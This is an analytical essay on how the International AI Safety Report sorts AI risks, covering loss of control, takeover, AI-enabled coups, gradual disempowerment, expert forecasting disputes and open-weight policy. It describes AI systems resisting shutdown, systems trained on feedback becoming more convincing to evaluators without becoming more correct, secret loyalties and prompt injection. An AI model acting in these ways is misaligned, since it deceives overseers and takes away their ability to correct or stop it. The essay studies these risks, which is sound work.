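The best reply is that producing a text requires many decisions, and each is a particular result. Someone had to decide whether loss of control would have a section, whether it belonged under malfunctions, and whether "hypothetical" should stay in the summary. Similarly, a judge decides before a verdict which evidence the jury may hear, and lawyers fight over those rulings because they matter. Seoighe's complaint about human rights assessments was about the agenda. Contributors with different views of AI could accept such decisions for different reasons, much as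 Sunstein describes.

The text also comes closer to practical advice than its stated neutrality suggests. In the conclusion of the interim report, Bengio and the other contributors wrote that the precautionary principle "implies an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into addressing the risks. A heading in the 2026 summary reads "Layering multiple approaches offers more robust risk management". The layers include safeguards in the models and measures that help society absorb harm. Narayanan and Kapoor have reason to favour layering because they expect people to limit AI's power at many points outside the system, while someone who fears a takeover can favour it because any single safeguard might fail against a very capable AI.

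The reply only partly succeeds. The chair can settle disputed wording by himself, so a finished sentence does not prove that contributors agreed on it, even for different reasons. Contributors can also support layering in general without deciding which layer governments should fund first, or whether developers must have all the layers in place before they train a more capable model.

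## Risks that belong to more than one category

Calling an AI system's behaviour a malfunction requires some idea of what the system was supposed to do. A kettle that won't boil water is malfunctioning because it was made to boil water. An AI system could be judged by at least three standards: what the developer intended, what training rewarded, and what the user asked for.

### What an AI system is supposed to do

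These standards can conflict because developers cannot write their intentions directly into a model. They choose a mathematical objective, and training adjusts the model until it scores well on that objective. Bengio and colleagues explain that the objective often captures only part of what developers want. For example, training may reward a language model for predicting the next word in a text, while the company wants accurate and helpful answers.

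An agent learned to collect a coin, but when researchers moved the coin, it still went to the old location. It repeated what training had rewarded, so it was not broken in any ordinary sense, but it did not do what its makers wanted. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training.

In goal misspecification, by contrast, the objective itself poorly represents what people want. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI systems were trained using people's feedback on their answers. The systems became better at convincing these evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

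The table applies the three standards to these experiments and to three invented cases.

| Behaviour | Developer's intention | What training rewarded | User's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent goes to the coin's old location | Fails | Repeats it | No separate user |
| Answers become more convincing but no more correct | Fails | Meets it | Fails |
| A chatbot gives a patient false medical advice | Fails | May meet it, if evaluators liked confident answers | Fails |
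| A chatbot writes a scam email that its developer trained it to refuse | Fails | Fails | Meets it |
| A companion app keeps a lonely user talking for hours, as designed | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |

The companion app may do harm without malfunctioning by any of the three standards. Bengio and colleagues define reliability as how far a system works as its developer or user intends, and the app is reliable by that definition. Their definition of misalignment also covers conflict with the intentions of particular communities or of society. The two sections on malfunctions therefore use different standards, and an app can meet one but not the other.

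### A mild word for an AI takeover

The International AI Safety Report classes both unreliable chatbots and an AI takeover as malfunctions. Experts who fear a takeover may find the word too mild, because it suggests a faulty part that an engineer can replace, while a system that took control from people would be pursuing the wrong goal very effectively. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes between models that fail at something people want and models that succeed at something people do not want. An unreliable chatbot belongs in the first group and a takeover in the second.

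People have had a similar argument about the word "accident". In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, the AI researcher David Krueger objected to dividing the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. Rob Bensinger replied that he thought the main problem with "accident" was that it sounds too minor for the destruction of a universe, since people also use it for breaking a plate.

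Sceptics may find "malfunction" apt because they can use the word without believing that a machine has ambitions. It implies that AI is a machine that people built and can fix, and it suggests familiar remedies such as testing, inspection and legal liability.

Plain words can also appeal to people who take the danger seriously. Another 2023 forum post, *Proposal*, recommends describing the risk from unaligned AI as a type of accident risk, partly because an AI is "just a machine after all", so that listeners don't assume the speaker means misuse. Steven Byrnes, who also replied to Krueger, said that people new to the subject tend to assume this even after he has corrected them many times. On this view, an unexciting word helps by separating the danger from stories about evil people and evil robots.

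### A person who directs an AI to undermine control

An engineer could copy a capable model onto rented computers and instruct it to resist every attempt to shut it down. If she wants to cause harm, this is malicious use under the sorting test, whose first criterion is human intent. Bengio and colleagues instead discuss such cases under malfunctions, in the section on loss of control. They say the motive could be malice or a belief that people should have less control over AI. They add that some people who become emotionally attached to AI systems may want to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons.

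If an engineer asks an AI system to resist shutdown for ethical reasons, she intends no harm, so a test based on intent to harm would not count this as malicious use. The system does what she asks and malfunctions only by its developer's standard. If the developer had also built it to resist shutdown, it would be doing what everyone responsible for it wanted, and "malfunction" would hardly fit.

Putting these cases under malfunctions makes sense if the outcome matters more than the cause. Once a system is outside anyone's control, even the engineer can't stop it, and people trying to regain control face much the same problem whether its goal came from an instruction or a training error. Bensinger similarly argued that a would-be dictator who fails to make his AI obey him belongs with the accidents, because his wishes no longer affect what happens. This favours the explanation given by experts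 concerned about takeover, that the system's ability to escape matters most.

The drawback is that the person gets less attention. Chin's list of measures against intentional harm includes checking who a company's customers are and detecting malicious users. Either measure might stop the engineer, even though it wouldn't correct a training error. A sceptic who sees AI as a tool would probably start with these measures.

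### A coup carried out with AI

A person could use AI to seize control of a country without ever losing control of the AI. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who want to seize power have usually needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, any of whom might refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar were especially concerned about systems loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties that an insider builds into a system, and powerful capabilities that only a few people can use.

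Under the sorting test, a coup carried out with AI is malicious use if seizing power counts as intending harm, though the plotters might say they are saving the country. Their AI need not malfunction, and progress in making AI systems obey their users could even help them. A coup is harder to classify if an insider has given the AI a secret loyalty, because the system would act against the company that sold it and the government that bought it while working as the insider intended. A coup may also have a systemic cause, since it is easier to carry out once an army and a civil service depend on AI.

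Seizing political power fits best under malicious use, but none of that category's four sections in the 2026 edition is about it. Davidson and Hadshar were both in the writing group. Concentration of power has no section of its own in any of the three categories, though the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists it among the wider impacts of AI in a foreword, and Bengio named it as a global threat in his speech to the Security Council.

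The label "malicious use" can also mislead people about who might misuse AI. Companies and governments usually design safeguards against misuse to stop outsiders. In a coup, the dangerous user may run the company or the government, and identity checks offer little protection against the person who controls those checks.

Calling an AI-assisted coup malicious use favours the sceptic's view that the danger comes from people using AI as a tool. An expert worried about AI takeover can reply that the plotters would have to trust AI systems with weapons while removing the people who might check what those systems do. A misaligned system would then have an unusually good opportunity to take power for itself.

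The two dangers also look alike to those who lose power. Chin uses the 1973 coup in Chile as a parallel for a sudden AI takeover. Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44% only six months before the coup, but the plotters coordinated in secret, and he could do little once the military turned against him. The dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years. Some defences, such as requiring several people to approve the use of force, might help against both human plotters and a misaligned AI.

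### An accident caused by competitive haste

Suppose a company hears that its rival will release a new AI agent next week. It skips a month of testing to release its own agent first, and that agent deletes a hospital's patient records. This is a malfunction, because nobody intended the harm and it came from how the system behaved.

That classification leaves out the competitive pressure, which Bengio and colleagues discuss in their chapter on managing risk. They add that other people suffer much of the harm when something goes wrong, and that governments can face similar pressure if they think rival countries will not slow down. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would count this pressure as part of the structure behind the accident.

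Krueger thinks most existential risk from AI is structural in this way. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He compares AI with climate change, which hardly anyone sets out to cause. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, because they don't bear all of the harm themselves. Calling the result an accident makes it sound unforeseeable and excuses people who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests that someone intended it. In Krueger's view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit.

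Several people defended the word "accident". Byrnes pointed out that Jimmy Carter's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while holding Boeing responsible. Shah thought "structural" was the more forgiving word, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

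Krueger called this a good point but still worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think developers only need to be more careful, when the incentives push them to be less careful. He said he objected mainly to treating "accident" and "misuse" as the only two options.

The defenders of "accident" have the stronger argument about the word, since people often blame one another for accidents. Krueger's objection to only two options is harder to answer. Byrnes himself described a war in which both sides use advanced AI and humanity dies in the crossfire. The AI systems might do exactly what their designers wanted, and he would not necessarily call either side a "bad actor".

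The International AI Safety Report includes systemic risks as a third category, so Krueger's complaint does not apply to it directly. But the report's systemic risks come from the wide deployment of AI, and a reckless release can do harm before the system is widely used. The hospital's loss therefore still counts as a malfunction, which favours an engineering explanation over an economic one. This does not help sceptics or experts concerned about AI takeover much, since both groups have reason to care about what companies are rewarded for.

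### Passive loss of control and gradual disempowerment

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues removed passive loss of control, in which people hand over too much to AI, from the malfunctions category. They now refer readers to the section on human autonomy, which they say only "partly" discusses similar scenarios.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give one of the fullest accounts of how passive loss of control could happen. Krueger is one of the co-authors. They contrast their scenario both with deliberate misuse and with a sudden takeover by misaligned AI, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

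1. Economies, cultures and states serve people's interests tolerably well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, and competition pushes organisations to use it.
3. The systems then have less reason to serve people. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, depends less on its citizens than one that taxes their wages.
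4. Losses in one system spread to the others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use their money to influence laws and public opinion.
5. People end up unable to influence what happens to them, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

None of these steps requires an AI system to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that making each system do what its designers want would not be enough to prevent this outcome, because the designers would face the same competitive pressure as everyone else.

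The economic part of the argument is based on how much economies now depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and workers have received about 60% of output for over a century. If AI did most of the work, their income would shrink unless governments redistributed wealth on an unprecedented scale. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version, in which people stay rich but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the harsher version, AI operations outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable.

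The loss of bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues describe is clearly a systemic risk under the sorting test. But the section on human autonomy in Bengio and colleagues covers a different kind of loss, to individuals' skills and wellbeing. It cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI, and it also discusses emotional dependence on chatbots. A person could keep all her mental skills and still lose her influence because nobody needs her work.

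The scenario therefore fits poorly under human autonomy. That heading suggests that the problem lies in individual habits, and the remedies Bengio and colleagues list for these include teaching people to use AI well and running drills to detect over-reliance. These would do little if companies that kept people in charge went out of business. The section on labour markets comes closer, but it concentrates on employment, wages and inequality. Two of the paper's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, were in the 2026 writing group, so the group almost certainly knew of the argument.

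People who doubt that AI systems have goals can accept more of this scenario than of a sudden takeover, though they may still doubt that AI will outperform people in almost every role. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to fall behind. The disagreement depends largely on whether oversight saves firms more than it costs, for instance by preventing expensive mistakes. The answer could differ between industries, and regulation could change it.

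### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, another member of the 2026 writing group, questions a different boundary in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which distinguishes two ways AI could lead to a permanent catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that the catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking over. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms weaken society over time until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

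Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then attackers use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, faults in AI systems disrupt hospitals, and governments are too distrusted and too busy with domestic problems to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

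Each part of this story fits a category in the International AI Safety Report. Deepfakes and cyberattacks are malicious uses, faulty hospital systems are malfunctions, and job loss is a systemic risk. The catastrophe comes from their combination, so a reader who assessed each category separately might find no existential risk. Kasirzadeh calls this "the risk fragmentation problem". She thinks separate schemes for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps where dangers can build up unnoticed.

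The distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophe does not match the one between active and passive loss of control. Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario ends in collapse, while in Kulveit and colleagues' milder scenario the economy thrives but no longer depends on people. An accumulative catastrophe requires society to become less able to recover from each new shock, but it does not require a single system to escape control.

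One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That example supports her claim that shocks spread, but not that recovery would be impossible, since most economies recovered from the pandemic.

Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it reflects how societies work, and she proposes monitoring for early signs of instability. But she leaves choosing thresholds and testing her model to later research. Bengio and colleagues mention that harms to individuals' autonomy could accumulate until they affect whole societies, but call this "highly speculative". That seems a fair judgement of the evidence, although the same could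 be said of a sudden takeover, which has its own section.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues describe societies sliding into disaster without serious opposition. People form movements, go on strike and vote governments out, and such resistance can slow or reverse a trend. Jedlička says both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse.

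Jedlička's criticism is somewhat too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They argue that economic pressure would weaken the political and cultural means of resisting it. But Jedlička is right that they give much less detail about resistance than about decline, which makes their scenarios look more inevitable than the evidence warrants.

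Jedlička adds a danger that fits none of the three categories. People who expect very powerful AI might act on that expectation before such AI exists, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. If fear of being replaced led to violent unrest, the harm would come from people's beliefs about the future rather than from anyone's use of AI, a system's behaviour or wide deployment.

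### Chapters that refer to one another

The simplest defence of the three categories is that they organise a long text, which they can do even if some risks fit more than one. Similarly, a medical textbook can cover diabetes in its chapter on hormones and mention it again in its chapter on the eye, and the chapters are still useful as long as a doctor can find what she needs.

Bengio and colleagues use cross-references for risks that belong to more than one category. Their section on reliability deals with unintended failures, but it includes a box on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a website or database so that an AI agent reading them acts against its user's wishes. Prompt injection therefore involves both malicious use and a malfunction. They explain the failure in the box and refer readers to the section on cyberattacks for more. In the section on loss of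 control, they likewise mention that competition may lead companies to cut back on safeguards, and refer readers to the chapter on managing risk.

Cross-references work well for prompt injection and reasonably well for competitive haste, but badly for passive loss of control, because readers who follow them find a section mostly about something else. They cannot help with a coup, which has no section to refer to. They also do little for Kasirzadeh's scenario, because they show that two risks are connected but not what happens when five occur together. A section on combined risks could describe this without any change to the categories.

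### Describing risks along several dimensions

Chin proposes describing each risk by its features instead of assigning it to a single category. He describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions. The table gives his summary for three of these risks.

| Dimension | What it describes | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
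|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether the harm is intentional | Intentional | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether AI succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted | Competent | Competent | Competent |
| Entity | Whether the risk comes from people, AI or both | Humans | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | Whether one agent causes the harm or several do by interacting | Single-agent | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
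| Linearity | Whether causes form a simple chain or include feedback and cascades | Linear | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Whether the harm spreads beyond those involved in the activity | Internalised | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | Whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of one | First-order | First-order | First-order |

The main advantage is that the answer to one question doesn't determine the answers to the others. The engineer who directs an AI to resist shutdown can count as an intentional cause, and the case can still be discussed as loss of control. The table also separates sudden from gradual loss of control by how each would happen, which the heading "malfunctions" cannot do. The entry for competency avoids the dispute about machine minds, since Chin says a sudden takeover requires an AI to be competent but not to have intentions.

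Chin also links the features to possible remedies. For unintentional harm, he suggests holding people accountable and investigating the causes of failures. For risks with feedback and cascades, he suggests analysing the whole system, because checking each part separately may miss how the parts interact. He adds a step-by-step account of how each risk might develop, since risks with similar features can need very different remedies. His example is AI surveillance that supports authoritarian rule, which resembles biological weapons on his dimensions but develops in a completely different way.

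The table's entries are less reliable than they look. Chin's text describes the competency and order of gradual loss of control as "variable", but his summary table lists them as "competent" and "first-order". He also marks the reach of biological weapons as internalised, meaning that the harm falls mainly on those involved in the activity, although most victims of a released virus would have had no part in it. Nine of the 42 entries in the full table are "variable". Chin acknowledges that his choice of dimensions is subjective and that he does not estimate how likely or severe the risks are.

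The intent dimension also has only two values, which brings back the division Krueger objected to. A company that skips safety tests to beat a rival does not intend the harm, so Chin's scheme would group it with companies that took every reasonable precaution. A third value for recklessness would fix this, although people would have to agree on what counts as reckless.

The seven dimensions would work better as a short profile at the start of each section, under the existing headings, than as a table of contents. Even with only the values Chin lists, they allow 192 combinations, too many for a chapter each. The profile for loss of control could show that a person may have directed the system and that competition may have contributed. However, contributors would have to agree on every entry, and they might well settle for "variable" where a sceptic and an expert concerned about AI takeover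 disagreed most.

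## What stays undecided: likelihood, priorities and policy

A government that wants to reduce the risks of AI has to decide which to tackle first and how much to spend on each. The three categories don't help with this because they sort risks by how the harm comes about, not by how likely or severe it is. Bengio and colleagues say the likelihood of loss of control is uncertain but its harm could be extreme. They also admit it is difficult to say how likely a model must be to undermine control before precautions should become mandatory.

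### Dividing a budget: an invented example

Suppose two readers accept every sentence of the International AI Safety Report. One puts the chance of people losing control of AI this century at 10%, and the other at 0.1%. Each has 100 units of safety spending to divide between loss of control and the report's other risks, in proportion to expected harm. All the numbers here are invented.

Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. Suppose loss of control would cause 100 points of harm, and the other risks together are certain to cause 1 point. The two readers agree on the text, and each divides a budget of 100 units in proportion to expected harm. The first reader gives loss of control a probability of 0.1, so its expected harm is 0.1 × 100 = 10 points and it receives 10/11 of the budget, or about 91 units. The second reader gives it a probability of 0.001, so its expected harm is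 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 points and it receives 0.1/1.1 of the budget, or about 9 units.

The result depends just as much on severity, which varies widely across the scenarios that Bengio and colleagues describe. A reader who counts the loss of all future generations might consider loss of control 10,000 times as bad as the other risks, while one who expects serious but survivable harm might consider it only as bad as the others combined.

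The split also depends on how well the spending works. If nobody knows which research will keep AI under control, a unit spent on loss of control might remove only a tenth as large a share of that risk as a unit spent elsewhere would remove of another. The readers would then multiply the expected harm from loss of control by a tenth before dividing the money. The table shows how many of the 100 units go to loss of control under each assumption.

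| Assumption | Reader who says 10% | Reader who says 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control is 100 times as bad as the other risks combined | 91 | 9 |
| It is 10,000 times as bad | 99.9 | 91 |
| It is only as bad as the other risks combined | 9 | 0.1 |
| It is 100 times as bad, but spending on it works a tenth as well | 50 | 1 |

Suppose two readers divide money between risks in proportion to expected harm. A reader who gives an outcome a 0.1% chance can end up with the same budget as one who gives it 10%, if she thinks the outcome would be 100 times worse than he does. Dividing the money this way is also a choice. If each unit of money removed the same share of a risk regardless of how much had already been spent on it, each reader would prevent the most harm by spending everything on the larger risk. Spreading the money makes sense when the first units spent on a risk reduce it more than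 later ones.

### A study that ranks the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered anonymously over several rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. In late 2025, the experts rated the risks within their expertise from a list of 24 AI risks, estimating the chance that each would cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

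If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts put this chance at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for the centralisation of power and 16.6% for competition between developers or states. All four scored between 3.47 and 3.49 on a five-point scale of expected severity. The International AI Safety Report has no separate section among its risks for competition or the centralisation of power, so a government that used its headings as a list of priorities would overlook two of the top four.

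Saeri and colleagues also asked what would happen if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The experts expected the chance of catastrophe from competition to fall by about 10 percentage points, to 7%, and the chance from misalignment to fall by 8 points, to 9%. Even with such measures, they put the chance of a catastrophe from environmental harm at 12%. These figures are only weak evidence of how well spending might work, because Saeri and colleagues left the measures vague, so the experts may have imagined different ones, and because larger risks have further to fall.

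The experts did not agree on which risks concerned them most. Each expert chose three, and weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8% of experts choosing them. The ranking by severity also depends on treating a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion as the same level of harm. Someone who considers the deaths far worse could accept all the experts' answers and still rank the risks differently.

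### Sceptics and concerned forecasters

The gap between the two invented readers is realistic. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes a forecasting tournament in which AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average. Superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate forecasting record, put it at 0.38%. The two groups remained almost as far apart after extensive discussion.

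The organisers then looked for the reasons for the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, describes a project from the spring of 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks the participants read, debated online and met by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

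At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this change came from argument. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

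Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Popular topics of debate, such as AI's near-term effects on the economy, were not strong cruxes.

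Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups saw a chance of around 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

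The two groups' forecasts began from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted real-world demonstrations. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents attacked outside companies, come closer to such a demonstration than anything the participants had seen. However, no system has shown that it could keep itself running against a determined effort to stop it.

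The Institute recruited people because they disagreed, so the project shows what two camps believed, not how experts in general divide. It also defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, and people could lose control of AI without either happening. When the Institute asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups' estimates were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

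Very different probabilities don't always lead to different policies. One sceptic wrote that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. Similarly, both readers in the spending example spend nearly all their money on loss of control if it is 10,000 times as bad as everything else.

### A larger panel in 2025 and 2026

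The Forecasting Research Institute now runs regular surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first report on these surveys, aimed to map the full range of views and the reasons behind them. *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's summary of the early results, reported that experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed and scale of those effects.

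The Institute later corrected how it had reported one question. It had asked panellists to predict how many of their colleagues would judge AI progress to be slow, moderate or rapid by 2030, but had reported the answers as the probability of each outcome. These are different measures, because a panellist certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid.

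The panel's views have moved as AI has improved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists repeated a forecast from nine months earlier of how AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance, which places electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the gap between them. However, the scale measures AI's impact, and people who agree that AI will matter as much as electricity can still disagree about whether it will escape control.

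AI came close to one of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 before the survey closed. The median expert expected that by then the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. In early May 2026, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The next survey, from May and June 2026, asked about catastrophes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert saw a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster saw a 70% chance. The typical expert and the typical superforecaster no longer disagree much about disasters of this size.

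Experts estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median estimate was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The pace of progress is therefore important, but this fivefold difference would probably account for only part of a gap like the one between the two camps of 2023, which differed by a factor of more than 160.

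Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose protective rules before a larger one happened. The participants in 2023 had also disagreed about how society responds, and better forecasts of AI capabilities would not settle that disagreement.

### Tools and agents

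Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a broader group. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. Their answers formed two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Respondents in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

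Some general statements still had wide support. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Experts can agree that researchers should be concerned, and endorse the same chapter on loss of control, while disagreeing about how large the danger is.

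Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from rejecting its premises. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, or had heard only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

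The evidence for this explanation is weak. People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so concern could lead to familiarity rather than the reverse. Field also had respondents read one of four short texts, ranging from a warning by Stuart Russell to a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction, and found no significant effect on their views. His explanation fits the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration less well, since they could summarise their opponents' arguments well and still barely changed their views. But unfamiliarity may explain more about people who, unlike those sceptics, have not spent weeks on the subject.

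Field's sample also limits what his survey can show. Only about one in ten of the people he contacted replied, and 9% of respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme. A few more answers could easily change the averages for that group.

### Open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own computers and alter it. People can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether governments should restrict such releases.

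Bengio and colleagues list substantial benefits of open-weight models. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most universities, small companies and poorer countries can't build one. They can instead adapt an open-weight model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and keep sensitive data on their own machines. Independent researchers can also look for flaws that the developer missed.

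The risks come from the same features. Users can train a model's safeguards away, and the developer can't monitor what they do with it or make them install a correction. The release is also irreversible, because deleting the weights from a website doesn't delete other people's copies.

Someone who gives most weight to a rare catastrophe can use this list to argue for restricting the release of the most capable models. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer or a government can still cut off access, but no order can do that for weights that people have already copied. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that in June 2026 the United States government cut off foreign users' access to two Anthropic models that were already on the market.

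Someone who expects people to contain most of the harm can use the same list to argue for building resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks. Bengio and colleagues give examples such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, keeping offline backups of computer systems and stockpiling vaccines. These measures protect against attacks whichever model the attackers use, including stolen closed models, and against attacks that involve no AI.

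Both policies have weaknesses. Restricting releases would deny a model's benefits to many people who would never misuse it, and it would work poorly if developers elsewhere kept releasing their models. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI risks. Resilience also suits some risks better than others. Hospitals can recover from a cyberattack, but recovering from a loss of control over AI would be extremely difficult at best and might be impossible.

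The shrinking gap between open and closed models hasn't resolved the dispute. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was about three months behind. Supporters of restrictions can argue that defenders now have only about three months to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model. Those who favor resilience can reply that defenders should therefore prepare now, since restricting one company would gain very little time.

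Experts in either camp might support either policy. One who fears an AI takeover might want open weights so that outsiders can check models for misalignment, while a sceptic about takeover might want to restrict a model that helps people make biological weapons. Governments can also combine the two policies, but they still have to decide how much of each to adopt.

Bengio and colleagues write that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, and that the tests should allow for people removing the safeguards. This is close to a recommendation, but they don't say what result should block a release or who should have the power to block it. They mention marginal risk as one possible standard.

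### The evidence dilemma

In all these choices, governments face the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. If they act too early, they may entrench useless or even harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious damage.

Both camps can accept this name because each sees its main worry in it. Narayanan and Kapoor have warned about drastic interventions against a superintelligence that may never come, while Bengio and Hinton fear that people will act too late. The name helps policymakers see that waiting is also a decision and can do harm. But they still have to judge which mistake would be worse and how much evidence is enough.

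A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why more research may not settle the matter. Suppose a precaution has a downside of 1 point and would prevent a harm of 100 points, but only if a government adopts it now. It is worth adopting if the chance of the harm is above 1%. The reader who says 10% would adopt it, and the reader who says 0.1% would wait. Better evidence might eventually lead them to agree, but by then the precaution would no longer work.

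People also disagree about what counts as evidence. In the 2023 collaboration, the concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments that the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future. If a government waited for a real-world demonstration of a risk before acting, the sceptics might think it had acted at the right time, while the concerned group might think it had acted far too late.

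When the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report came out, Bengio said that several concerns had been only theoretical until the past year, and that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage the risks. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he concluded that it was now up to policymakers to act. Speaking as a researcher and not as the report's chair, he added that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement, as they did with nuclear weapons, though the report itself contains no such advice.

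### A text that names its disputes

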